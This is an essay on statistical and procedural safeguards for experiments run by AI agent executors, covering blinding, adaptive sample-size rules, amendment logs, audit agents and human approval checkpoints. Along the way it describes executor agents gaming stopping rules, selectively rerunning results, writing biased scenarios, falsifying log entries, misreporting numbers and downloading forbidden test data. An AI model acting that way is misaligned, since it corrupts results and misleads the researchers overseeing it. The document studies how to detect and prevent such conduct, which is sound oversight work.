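In an AI laboratory, a program can do most of the independent committee's job. The researchers write the adaptation rule as code, and people approve it together with the plan. During the experiment, a separate process, the monitor, receives the grades, applies the rule at the scheduled time and sends the executor an instruction. The executor cannot read the grades or alter the monitor.

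Writing the rule as code makes the programmer settle cases that prose can leave open, such as what happens if one arm reaches 200 scenarios before the other, or if a grade is missing. The laboratory can also test the rule before starting by feeding the monitor 10,000 simulated experiments with no real effect. About 500 should end in a positive result. A count of 800 would suggest a fault, such as an interim threshold of 1.96 instead of the rule's 2.80.

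The executor is a language model, so if it can read the answers, it could grade them itself even when the grades are hidden. In the running example, it collects both the answers and the grades. The laboratory would have to send the answers straight from the models under test to the grader, and then to storage that the executor cannot open. The executor would still see whether each run had finished, how many had finished in each arm, and any error messages, which is enough to repair the 12 crashes in event A.

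The stopping rule stays valid even if the executor knows the interim result, as long as the plan fixes everything else. The danger is that the executor might act on the result in other ways, such as rerunning answers that look wrong or inspecting the grader only when the counts are disappointing. An executor that has seen no results by arm can also make more changes on its own, because it stays in the sorting table's column for proposers who saw nothing or only pooled data.

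Blinding the executor makes faults in the grader harder to catch. In event B, the executor found the fault by looking at the answers, and it would probably have missed the fault if it couldn't see them. Someone else therefore has to check the grader. A person, or a second agent with no part in running the experiment, could read 50 graded answers at fixed points, regardless of the counts, with nothing to show which model produced them.

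### How adaptation rules fail

An instruction can itself reveal the result. ICH notes that anyone who knows how a trial recalculates its sample size can work backwards from the new size to the interim effect. Suppose the laboratory's rule had been to choose the sample size that gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference seen so far. In event C the monitor would have asked for about 1,674 scenarios per arm, and an executor that knew the formula could have worked out that the difference was five points.

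ICH's remedy is to offer only a few possible sizes, so that many different results lead to the same action. Under the rule described earlier, an executor told to go on to 1,200 learns only that z was between 0.5 and 2.0, not which method was ahead. The monitor can disclose even less by releasing scenarios in batches of 100 without ever stating a total, much as ICH suggests telling trial sites only that recruitment has not yet reached its target. The executor would then not know about an extension until it passed 400. ICH also lets researchers keep the details of the rule in a confidential document, and a laboratory could likewise leave the rule out of the executor's copy of the plan.

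Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate of a vague rule such as "add scenarios if the effect looks promising", because it sets neither the number to add nor the threshold to use afterwards. Such a rule may be worse than no rule, since the executor can cite it as permission and a reader may mistake the change for a planned one.

A single discretionary clause can undo a precise rule. Suppose the laboratory keeps its thresholds but adds that the executor, which can now see the interim result, "may adjust the decision to extend where circumstances warrant". An executor biased toward a positive result might extend to 1,200 scenarios whenever z is below 1, to give a weak result a chance to improve, and stop at 400 whenever z is between 1 and 2.8, to keep a promising result from weakening. Each decision would look sensible by itself, but together they would raise the false-positive rate from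 5% to about 6.5%. The increase is modest, but this executor has only two sample sizes to choose from. The rate would rise further if it could pick any number of scenarios after seeing the counts.

Discretion is less of a problem when it can only make a positive result harder to obtain. If the executor may abandon a hopeless experiment early, the false-positive rate cannot rise, although a real effect may go undetected. This is why ICH can recommend futility rules that researchers may override while warning against improvised changes elsewhere. A laboratory that wants to leave room for judgement should leave it in decisions of this kind, or use a statistical method that tolerates departures from the rule.

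Careful drafting does not help with an event that nobody foresaw, and a rule that works as written may then make matters worse. In event B, the faulty grader produces a z of 1.12, so the monitor would extend the experiment to 1,200 scenarios per arm, all graded by the same faulty program. With refusals graded correctly, z would have been 2.38 and the same rule would have ended the experiment at 400. Tripling the sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the grading error. The monitor cannot detect the error because it receives only grades, and the plan contains no instruction for replacing the grader.

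## Changing the design when the plan has no rule for it

The false-positive rate can still be known after a change that the plan didn't foresee. It stays known if whoever decides on the change has seen no results by arm. It can also stay known if they have seen all the results, as long as the rest of the experiment is analyzed with a suitably strict test. Such a test can keep the rate known after event C but not after event B.

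### Deciding without results by arm

After 200 scenarios per arm, the two arms together have given 110 deceptive answers out of 400. If the new training method makes no difference, those 110 are split between the arms by chance, and nobody can infer the split from the total. Someone who knows only the total can therefore enlarge the sample or choose a different test, even if the plan never mentioned doing so, and the final comparison will still give false positives at very nearly the planned rate.

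The argument works because the experiment tests the claim that there is no difference. If a laboratory instead wants to show that a cheaper method is no more than five points worse than the current one, it tests the claim that a real difference exists. Pooled figures can contain some information about that difference. ICH warns that the usual analysis of such trials may give too many false positives even after a blind change of sample size.

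A fresh session of the agent can make such a decision from the plan, the pooled count, the number of finished runs and the proposed change. A script should assemble this material, because the executor has seen the grades. The session should have no access to the project's files, where it could look up the grades.

An executor that knows the counts can still let the results influence the decision by choosing when to ask. If it requests an inspection of the grader only when the new method is doing badly, the results have affected the change, even though the session that agreed to it never saw them. A fresh session therefore cannot rescue event B after the fact. The executor can also ask ten sessions and act on the answer it likes best. A laboratory can prevent both problems by sending the questions on a fixed schedule and making the first answer final.

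The material may reveal the results even with the labels removed. In event B, the grader wrongly marked 18 refusals as deceptive, and 14 of them came from the new method. A session that read the unlabeled answers might guess that the model that refuses more is the newly trained one, and would then know which arm a rule about refusals would help. Showing the session counts instead of answers is safer, but only if each count combines both arms. If the executor runs one arm for 50 scenarios and then the other for 50, counts listed by batch would show the results for each arm.

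Event C needs a different solution because the reason for a much larger sample is the five-point difference, which is hidden from a blind session.

### The conditional error principle

*Adaptive Group Sequential Designs for Clinical Trials* (Müller and Schäfer, 2001) presents a method for changing a trial's design after seeing its interim results. According to *An algorithm for the calculation of exact confidence* (Hack, 2007), it is the most general way to do this while preserving the overall false-positive rate. Researchers can use it to change the sample size, the number and spacing of interim looks, and the schedule for spending alpha.

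With this method, researchers can stop partway through an experiment and use the data so far to calculate the chance that the original test will end in a false positive. They may then replace the rest of the experiment with a different design, provided that its chance of a false positive is no greater than the chance they calculated.

The plan's two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% chance of a false positive in each direction. Let $t$ be the fraction of the planned data already collected, $z_1$ the test statistic from those data, and $z_2$ the statistic from the remaining data alone. The final statistic is then approximately

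$$z = \sqrt{t}\,z_1 + \sqrt{1-t}\,z_2$$

If there is no effect, $z_2$ is pure luck and follows the standard normal distribution. The chance that the final z will pass 1.96, given $z_1$, is called the conditional error:

$$A(z_1) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 - \sqrt{t}\,z_1}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $x$. In event C, half the data are in and $z_1$ is 1.12, so

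$$A = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 - \sqrt{0.5}\times 1.12}{\sqrt{0.5}}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.65) \approx 0.049$$

The conditional error depends heavily on how the first half went:

| z at 200 scenarios per arm | Conditional error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 1.12 (event C) | 4.9% |
| 2.0 | 22% |

If there is no effect, the conditional error averages exactly 2.5% over all possible first halves. Replacing the second half with another test that has the same conditional error therefore leaves the overall false positive rate at 2.5%.

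In event C, the laboratory can now run a second stage of any size and test it alone at the 4.9% level, so z from the new scenarios must exceed 1.65. The test excludes the first 200 scenarios per arm because the laboratory already used them to set its level. If the true rates are 30% and 25%, about 990 new scenarios per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 200 per arm that remain under the original plan would give about a 30% chance.

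The adaptation rule in the previous section needed 1,000 extra scenarios per arm for the same 80%, so lacking a rule adds almost no computing. It does cause a delay, because the executor has seen results by arm and must stop for approval. The laboratory also gives up nearly all chance of confirming that the new method is worse, because the conditional error in that direction is only about 1 in 20,000.

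The laboratory must fix the size and test of the second stage before running any of it, and must use new scenarios. The timing of the look does not matter, even if the results prompted it. If there is no effect, the expected future value of the conditional error equals its current value, so choosing when to recalculate it gives no advantage on average. If the laboratory looks and then changes nothing, it can run the original test as planned.

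### Adding data as if nothing had happened

The obvious alternative is to add 990 scenarios per arm, pool them with the first 200 and apply the usual threshold of 1.96. This would do little harm in event C, because the new scenarios would again need a z of about 1.65. The ordinary test happens to be almost exactly as strict as the corrected one here.

That agreement depends on the interim result and on the number of scenarios added. Suppose z had been 1.9 at the halfway point. The original test would then have had a 19% chance of ending in a false positive. If the executor added only 13 scenarios per arm and tested all the data at 1.96, the chance would be about 32%, because z would need to rise only slightly to cross the threshold. An executor that always chose the most favourable extension would raise the false-positive rate in that direction from 2.5% to about 6.2%. If it could keep adding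 data and testing indefinitely, it would eventually get a false positive every time.

The person approving an extension cannot judge it by the proposed sample size unless they also know what the executor would have proposed after other interim results. They don't need to know this if they use the conditional error.

### Combination tests

Bauer and Köhne had published a related solution in 1994. Their method summarises each stage of an experiment by a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable if there is no effect, and then combines the two. In the best-known version, the analyst multiplies the p-values and reports an effect if

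$$p_1 \times p_2 \le c, \qquad \text{where } c\,(1-\ln c) = \alpha$$

For a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, $c$ is about 0.0038. The second stage's sample size can depend on the first stage's results because, if there is no effect, $p_2$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the sample size.

In event C, $p_1$ is 0.131, so $p_2$ would have to be 0.029 or less. That is stricter than the conditional error's 0.049, so the laboratory would need about 1,190 new scenarios per arm instead of 990 for an 80% chance of success. Another version adds the two z values with fixed weights instead of multiplying p-values. With equal weights, its threshold is $z_2 = 1.65$, the same as in the conditional error calculation.

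An analyst who chose among these versions after seeing the first stage could pick the one with the easiest threshold, which would raise the false-positive rate. ICH therefore requires researchers to specify the rule for combining stages in advance. A combination test can handle an unforeseen change of sample size only if the plan already includes the test. If it doesn't, researchers can use the conditional error principle, because it works from the original test.

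A laboratory could easily prepare for this by stating in every plan that, if the sample size changes, the analyst will weight the two stages by their planned sizes. If the sample size stays the same, the weighted test gives essentially the same result as the ordinary test.

### When the outcome changes

These methods do not work for event B because they require the hypothesis to stay the same. The original test was about answers that the old grader marked as deceptive, including refusals. The repaired grader measures something else, so the conditional error from the old measure does not limit false positives on the new one.

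Suppose the new method made the model refuse less often but left its rate of deception unchanged. The faulty grader might then count 60 deceptive answers under the current method and 42 under the new one, which gives a z of 2.07 and a conditional error of 24%. If the laboratory repaired the grader and tested new scenarios at the 24% level, it would have a 24% chance of wrongly reporting less deception. The conditional error is calculated as if the new method's lead in the first half were due to chance, but that lead came from a real difference in refusals.

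Using the corrected counts from event B is no better. Their z of 2.38 would give a conditional error of 35%, but the laboratory can't use that figure because the executor chose the outcome after seeing the results. The laboratory should still repair the grader, but label the existing result as exploratory and test the new outcome from the beginning on fresh data.

Clinical researchers have made similar changes. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, a review of trial reports, describes a leukaemia trial that compared the drugs fludarabine and chlorambucil. The investigators replaced the main outcome, complete remission, with the time until the disease progressed, citing the response rate in the chlorambucil group. Results from one arm had prompted the change, although the new outcome may have been the better measure.

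### The CAPRICORN trial

A trial can also change an outcome without affecting the false-positive rate, and the change may still turn out badly. CAPRICORN tested the heart drug carvedilol in 1,959 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a recent heart attack. Its original main outcome was death from any cause. According to the same review of trial reports, the data monitoring committee noted during the trial that fewer patients were dying than predicted, so the trial could not reach its planned power with its planned size.

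The steering committee responded by adding a second main outcome, death or hospital admission for a cardiovascular problem. More patients would have one of these events than would die, so the change would probably increase power. The committee assigned 4.5% of the 5% significance level to the new outcome and 0.5% to death alone, which kept the chance of at least one false positive at no more than 5%. The stated reason concerned deaths in both arms combined, which suggests that the change was blind, although monitoring committees often see results by arm.

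*Effect of carvedilol on outcome after myocardial infarction* (2001) reported the results:

| Outcome | Carvedilol (975 patients) | Placebo (984 patients) | Share of the 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 4.5% | No significant difference |
| Death from any cause | 116 (12%) | 151 (15%) | 0.5% | p = 0.03, missed |

Under the original plan, the difference in deaths would have passed the 5% threshold. Under the amended plan, the trial failed on both outcomes.

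Coats (2001), in *CAPRICORN*, called the trial "officially neutral despite showing convincing clinical benefit". Coats blamed the new outcome's failure on the many admissions for non-specific chest pain, and described the threshold for deaths as punitive and unachievable. But the exact p-value for deaths was 0.031, so the result would have missed the threshold even with an equal split of 2.5% for each outcome. The harm came from splitting the 5% at all. The committee could have kept death as the only main outcome and enrolled more patients or followed them for longer.

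Restoring the old threshold afterwards would have raised the chance of a false positive to as much as 9.5%, because the investigators could have claimed success on either the new outcome at 4.5% or deaths at 5%. The American College of Cardiology's *CArvedilol Post-infaRct survIval COntRolled evaluatioN* (2010) describes the drug as apparently beneficial but notes that the reduction in deaths missed the revised criterion.

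Coats expected neither the European Union nor the United States to license this use of the drug. But in January 2003, FDA advisers voted that other carvedilol studies and experience with similar drugs supported this use, and the agency approved it that March. Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* puts the missed threshold at 0.004 and reports that the drug's label did not mention the miss. The label the FDA published in July 2023 still gives the p-value of 0.03 without the threshold. In a briefing document on another heart drug, the FDA (2020) called approval after a trial had missed its main target "unusual but not unprecedented" and cited CAPRICORN as one of four precedents.

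The drug carvedilol had already caused a similar dispute. Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* describes a 1996 report in which 7.8% of about 400 patients on placebo died, compared with 3.2% of about 700 on the drug. Death was neither a primary nor a secondary outcome, and the trial had found no significant effect on its primary outcome, exercise tolerance. The statistician Lemuel Moyé argued that the failed test of the primary outcome had used up the trial's allowance for false positives, so the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. The FDA's advisers first voted against the drug, but a committee with more clinicians backed it in 1997.

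A later trial in severe heart failure supported carvedilol, with 130 deaths among 1,156 patients on the drug and 190 among 1,133 on placebo. But Sensible Medicine also describes two drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, that seemed to reduce deaths greatly in a first trial and failed to do so in larger ones. Carvedilol's later success therefore does not show that it was safe to trust an unexpected result.

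CAPRICORN's result deserved more trust than the 1996 one because its investigators had chosen death as the main outcome before the trial began, not after seeing the results. A reader could reasonably find the result persuasive and still accept that the trial had failed its own test. The FDA's advisers avoided choosing by relying on evidence from other studies.

### Why regulators remain wary

A test can control false positives and still give a result that few people would accept. Suppose z is 2.5 after 200 scenarios per arm, and the laboratory adds 1,000 more per arm. The conditional error is now 39%, so the new scenarios need a z of just 0.27, or a difference of about half a percentage point. The laboratory could then report an effect even though an ordinary test of all 1,200 scenarios per arm would give a z of about 1.27, because the first 200 scenarios count as much as the next 1,000.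 Requiring the ordinary test to pass as well is a sensible safeguard. It can only make a false positive less likely, and it would change almost nothing in event C.

ICH's draft excludes unplanned changes. ICH also asks for a nearly unbiased estimate of the effect, which the conditional error calculation does not provide. In event C, the laboratory could get an unbiased estimate by using only the new scenarios, but it would have to discard the first 200 per arm.

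The calculation allows for a sample size based on the interim results, but it assumes that the executor runs the second stage fairly. An executor that must write 990 new scenarios and knows the new method is five points ahead might write scenarios that favor that method. The laboratory can reduce this risk by drawing the scenarios at random from a pool that existed before the interim analysis, and by giving the second stage to a new session that has not seen the results.

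ICH acknowledges that even the most rigorous procedures may not fully guarantee a trial's integrity, so it wants reviewers to compare the results from before and after an adaptation and to consider who had access to which data. In event C, that comparison would detect only a large problem. With 200 scenarios per arm in one stage and 990 per arm in the other, the two stages' estimates of the difference between arms would have to be nearly ten percentage points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation.

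## Keeping an amendment log

No statistical method can restore the false-positive rate after the repair in event B, so anyone judging the result needs to know how the repair came about. A laboratory can record this in an amendment log, a file kept with the plan that has one entry for each change.

### What an entry contains

Each entry needs a number, a time and the version of the plan it changes. It quotes the old and new text in full, because nobody can rerun the original analysis from a summary such as "improved the handling of refusals". It also gives the reason for the change, lists the affected runs and names whoever approved the change.

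The entry should also state whether each person involved had by then seen no data, pooled data or results by arm. A reason alone is weak evidence, because people can give a respectable reason for almost any change, including the repair in event B.

The last item is the direction in which the change could push the result. Proposers can often work this out without calculating anything. For example, counting refusals as not deceptive helps whichever model refuses more. The direction is most useful once a log has many entries. Suppose nine of ten data-informed changes favour the new method. If each change were equally likely to favour either arm, at least nine would favour the new method only about 1% of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, since one fault can lead to several changes in the same direction, but someone who saw the changes one at a time might never think to look for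 one.

### Writing the entry first

Researchers can plan for an amendment in advance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how much of an AI's assessment to show people who are judging whether claims are true. They wrote in their original plan that they would register an amendment after the first round to specify what the second would test. In the amendment, they added a fifth way of presenting the AI's assessment to the four they had planned, reduced the claims per condition from ten to eight, and explained why. Each participant would still judge 40 claims. They did not state in the amendment which first-round results they had seen, but this does little harm if they test the second round separately, because its 2,000 participants provide new data.

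An amendment in Fujimura's study of research agents came too late for one of the runs it covered. The registered plan called for five runs and excluded an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as the first of the five and drop the last planned run. Fujimura had a good reason, since the pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings. Fujimura wrote the change down before the next run began, but reported it as a deviation because the pilot's result was already known. CrossAudit, a research programme in which AI agents worked under an amendable plan, also had late amendments.

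Because the timing of an amendment matters so much, readers need proof of it. Version control software such as Git provides part of that proof. Each time someone saves a set of changes (a commit), Git calculates an identifier from the new contents and the previous commit's identifier. The identifier is a hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the data changes, so anyone who alters an old commit also changes the identifier of every later one.

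Git does not prove when someone wrote an entry. Its dates come from whoever makes the commit, and an executor with full access could rebuild the history with false dates. To guard against this, the laboratory can send each new hash to an outside service that stores it with the time. Anyone with the text can later recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed by the recorded time. The laboratory can keep the plan private, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

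The timestamp still doesn't prove that the run came after the entry. An executor could run the affected step, look at the result, write the entry, have it timestamped and run the step again. The program that launches the runs should therefore be outside the executor's control and should record every start with the hash of the current plan. Nobody can know the hash before the text exists, so a run recorded with the new plan's hash must have started after the entry was written. The list of starts would also show the earlier, unofficial run.

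### The full entry for event B

The executor's entry might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 1; 3 March, 14:20 UTC |
| Plan version | Changes 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Old text | "The grader marks each answer as deceptive or not." |
| New text | "The grader marks each answer as deceptive or not. A refusal is not deceptive and stays in the total. Answers collected before version 1.1 do not enter the main test." |
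| Reason | The grader marks refusals as deceptive, but a model that declines to answer has not deceived anyone. |
| What prompted it | The executor inspected the grader after seeing the counts. The plan had not scheduled an inspection. |
| What each person or agent had seen | Executor: the answers, and the counts by arm under both grading rules. Lead researcher: nothing before this entry. |
| Direction | Favours the new method, which produced 14 of the 18 refusals. At 200 scenarios per arm, the deceptive counts change from 60 and 50 to 56 and 36, and z from 1.12 to 2.38. |
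| Runs affected | The 400 answers so far, which the executor has already recounted, and all later runs. |
| Approval | Lead researcher; decision and time to follow. The executor runs nothing under version 1.1 until then. |

The executor recounted the first 400 answers before writing the entry, so the change is a deviation for those answers and an amendment for later ones. The executor should have written the entry as soon as it found the fault, so that the lead researcher could decide how to treat refusals without knowing that the decision would move z past 1.96.

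Everyone who reads the entry also sees the results by arm. If other people or agents need to stay blind, the laboratory can put the counts in a restricted file and include only that file's hash in the log. The restricted file then has the same protection against later editing as the entry itself.

### How well people record their changes

Researchers who report changes to their plan only when they write up a study leave many of them out. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) could compare 27 psychology studies in detail with their registered plans. The original researchers followed the plan throughout in two studies. In the other 25, they disclosed every departure in one study, some in 15 and none in nine. They fully disclosed changes to the sample size in six of the 11 studies that had them, but changes to the analysis in only five of 18.

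These studies appeared between 2015 and 2017, when preregistration was new in psychology. Some of the departures were trivial, such as testing 81 children instead of 80, but the team gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so it may have missed others. Later studies also had undisclosed departures. Claesen and colleagues cite a review that found them in 65% of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020.

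Several authors told the team that removing duplicate internet addresses was standard practice and did not need reporting. If researchers log every change as they make it, they do not have to decide months later which ones to mention.

Updating a plan can also make it harder to follow. For two studies, the team found so many versions and partial updates that it could not identify the final plan. A laboratory should therefore keep a complete copy of the current plan as well as the log. The team counted a plan as accessible only if it was permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify and held by a third party.

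Willroth and Atherton's reporting form in *Best Laid Plans* covers many of the same details as a log entry: the original plan, the departure, its type, reason and timing, and how it affects the reader's interpretation. A separate table covers steps that the plan did not mention. Researchers usually complete such a form when they write the paper, but an executor can fill it in during the experiment. Someone also has to check it. The Association for Psychological Science describes a survey of 34 journal editors, who said they compared papers with their plans only about 65% of the time, and 35% of them had no formal way of checking for departures.

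Medical researchers have a more established practice of logging amendments. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every trial plan should cover, including the date and identifier of the plan's version, how the researchers will tell the relevant parties about important changes, and who will have access to interim results. Chan and colleagues also call for an audit trail that dates and describes the changes in each version.

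### The retraction of a paper on rigour

Even experts on preregistration can misreport what they planned. In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on the benefits of rigorous methods, including preregistration. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the paper reported that these methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses.

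Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability had not been the project's original outcome, and that the authors had not preregistered their analyses of it, though they said they had. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing, among other faults, the selection of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024) points out in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration.

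Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, reports that the investigation took more than seven months. Part of the work was searching the project's online files for the pilot study plans that the paper said existed, and only a handful turned up. If the authors had logged the new outcome and noted that they had already seen the data, a reader could have found the change in minutes. The authors could still have published the replicability result as exploratory.

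### Records that the executor does not write

An executor can log a change as soon as it makes it, but the entry may still be wrong. In three of Fujimura's runs, software had condensed the agent's long conversation into a summary. The agent then mistook an old instruction to resume work for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. In one run it noticed the error and withdrew the extra entry. The extra minutes matter little in a 12-hour run, but the agent had logged something that had not happened. Fujimura therefore took all the times from the records of a separate managing agent.

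Papers written by agents contain similar errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe papers that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repeat runs when there had been nine. If a plan had called for 400 passes, readers of such a paper would not know that the experiment had deviated from it.

Such errors are hard to catch automatically. A simple search of the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A stricter program also compared the words around each number with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had a proper source, but it certified only about a third of all the numbers that had one. For a log, having a script copy counts such as 56 and 36 directly from the stored grades is safer than letting the executor type them.

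In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) argue that the whole record should be outside the agent. An agent that keeps its own record can rewrite it, may lose it when its conversation resets, and leaves no history of who changed what. Their system allows adding to the evidence or openly marking it as invalid, but not erasing it to make the story neater.

The system running the experiment can record most of the facts in an entry, such as when a file changed and who had opened the grades, but the executor has to write the reason for the change. Keeping both the system's record and the executor's own account lets a reviewer compare them. If the executor writes that it has seen only pooled data, but the system's record shows that it opened the counts by arm 20 minutes earlier, the reviewer knows that the entry is false.

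### What audit agents find

System records are often too long for a person to read, so a laboratory needs other agents to search them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves its state after each task the directing agent delegates. The saved files include the agents' conversations, interim results and settings. The system also labels each version of the code with the task that produced it. Audit agents can search all of this but cannot change anything in their standard mode.

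To test the audit agents, the researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's reports and altered 25 to make the results look better. They scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that an agent flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, so without the records the model probably flagged very few.

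The organisation of the records also mattered. The auditors did worse when the researchers ran the same test on two other systems. In one case, a report had dropped a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence was still in the files but was scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

Audit agents also helped people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. The four with an audit agent and the full records found 3.50 planted errors each on average, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. With so few reviewers, the size of the gap is uncertain. The first group had both the agent and the full records, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

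Both tests involved reports that misrepresented a sound record. A bad decision that the system recorded accurately may be harder for an auditor to spot, although an audit agent did find one in one of the project's genetics studies, where the research agent had grouped genes as relatives only because their names began with the same letters. DiscoveryAgent also has no fixed plan, so Queen and colleagues did not test whether auditors can find deviations from one. That task is similar, since the auditor would compare the records with a plan instead of a report, but something missing from the plan would be hard to find with either comparison.

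### What a log cannot do

An amendment log contains only the changes someone noticed, so it would have missed the lost conditions in the AI Village. System records may preserve evidence of such a mistake, but someone still has to compare them with the plan. A program can do some of the comparison, and LoopTitan used an automatic checker.

Logs can also become too long to be useful. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments. If one in ten had required an amendment, and a person needed ten minutes to judge each amendment, reading the log would have taken nearly 12 hours. The laboratory can list infrastructure repairs separately and ask people to read only the entries that affect the sample size, outcome, grader, test or comparison. But an executor could then hide a serious change, such as selective reruns, among the repairs, so a reviewer should check a random selection of them against the system's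 records.

The main limitation of a log is that it does not prevent the executor from acting. The executor in event B could write a perfect entry, continue with the new grading rule and report z = 2.38 as a confirmatory result before anyone had read the entry. In one project, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that the researchers had told it to avoid. An audit agent later used the records to identify the round in which this happened, so the researchers could return to an earlier saved state and repeat only the affected work. They blocked the web addresses before restarting.

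## Stopping for human approval

With a checkpoint in event B, the executor would have had to stop and get a person's approval before reporting z = 2.38. But a checkpoint protects the experiment only if the person understands the request and is willing to refuse it. Studies of people who approve AI agents' actions suggest that they often approve requests without examining them carefully, partly because the agents ask too often and give them too little information.

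### Where to place checkpoints

The sorting table determines which amendments stop the run. The plan can also include checkpoints, for instance after the first ten scenarios per arm, so that a person looks at the work even if the executor has noticed nothing wrong.

Failures are a good trigger for a checkpoint. *NORA* (2026), which describes a research agent for spatial data science, warns that when code fails or a dataset is missing, the agent may find other data, alter the analysis or even reframe the question. An agent could log any of these changes as a repair.

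In *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran an instrument that measures the composition of thin films with an ion beam. The beam destroys the spot it measures, so a bad measurement can't be repeated in the same place. Before the run, a researcher reviewed the plan twice, once to check that the measurements were the right ones and once to check that the finished program was safe to run. During the run, the agent paused after every measurement and chose one of four actions fixed in the plan. It could accept the result, correct a setting by a stated formula and measure again at a spare location, retry once with the same settings, or hold the run until a person answered. Most of the pauses involved no person, because the plan already specified what the agent could do alone. The agent took 35 measurements in 8.1 hours and made three corrections under the plan's rules, and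 the study needed less than two hours of a researcher's attention.

Ievlev and colleagues also point out that some sequences should run without interruption. If the time between measurements is part of the experiment, a pause changes the experiment, so the executor should wait until the sequence ends before stopping. The running example has a milder version of this problem, because the grader's provider might update the model during the wait. The executor should therefore run the same number of scenarios in both arms before it stops.

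A laboratory could also try to calculate where stops are worthwhile. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for this in *When Should Users Check?*. It weighs the time a person spends checking an agent's work against the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. They tested the model's schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

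The model suits tasks where the output is clearly right or wrong and an error mainly wastes time. Under it, event B would seem less important than it is. Regrading 400 stored answers takes minutes, so a wrong decision about the grader is quick to undo, but the experiment measures the wrong thing until someone undoes it. Checkpoints for amendments should depend on how a change affects the conclusion as well as how long it would take to reverse.

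### What the request should contain

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. One request to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

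Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a better request might show. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from agents handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set earlier, such as sending an auditor only summary totals. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

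| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

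Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory. The volunteers also knew nothing about research amendments, and half the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which is rare in practice. Still, the same facts matter when reviewing a change to an experiment: the plan's original wording, the exact change, its combined effect with earlier changes, and evidence that the reviewer can check.

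Medical regulators ask for much the same. The European Union requires the old and new wording, with the changes marked, and an explanation. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a German drug regulator, does not accept "clarification" on its own as a reason. It also reviews only one substantial change to a trial at a time, which would be a useful rule for an AI laboratory. Suppose the executor in event B had also asked for a larger sample because the arms differed by only five points. Repairing the grader widens the difference to ten points, which removes the reason for the larger sample.

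### The request for event B

The request below gives the evidence, the options and a recommendation. It has two parts because the lead researcher should decide what counts as deception before learning which method that decision favours. The log entry therefore keeps the counts for each arm in a restricted file until the researcher's answer to part one is recorded.

| Part one | |
|---|---|
| Change | Log entry 1, from plan version 1.0 to 1.1 |
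| Question | Should the grader count a refusal as a deceptive answer? |
| Old text | "The grader marks each answer as deceptive or not." |
| Proposed addition | "A refusal is not deceptive and stays in the total." |
| Evidence | Among the 400 answers so far, in both arms together, the grader marked 18 refusals as deceptive. |
| Possible answers | Yes, no, or a request for more evidence |

If the lead researcher answers that a refusal is not deceptive, part two opens:

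| Part two | |
|---|---|
| What prompted the request | The executor inspected the grader after seeing the counts by arm. |
| Effect on the results so far | Deceptive answers change from 60 and 50 to 56 and 36, and z from 1.12 to 2.38. The repair favours the new method. |
| Option 1 | Keep the old grader, finish at 400 scenarios per arm and run the planned test. Its false-positive rate stays known, but it counts refusals as deception. |
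| Option 2 | Repair the grader, leave the first 400 answers out of the main test and run 400 new scenarios per arm. This takes 800 further runs instead of 400. |
| Option 3 | Repair the grader, regrade the first 400 answers and finish at 400 scenarios per arm. This takes no extra runs, but the false-positive rate is unknown and the result is exploratory. |
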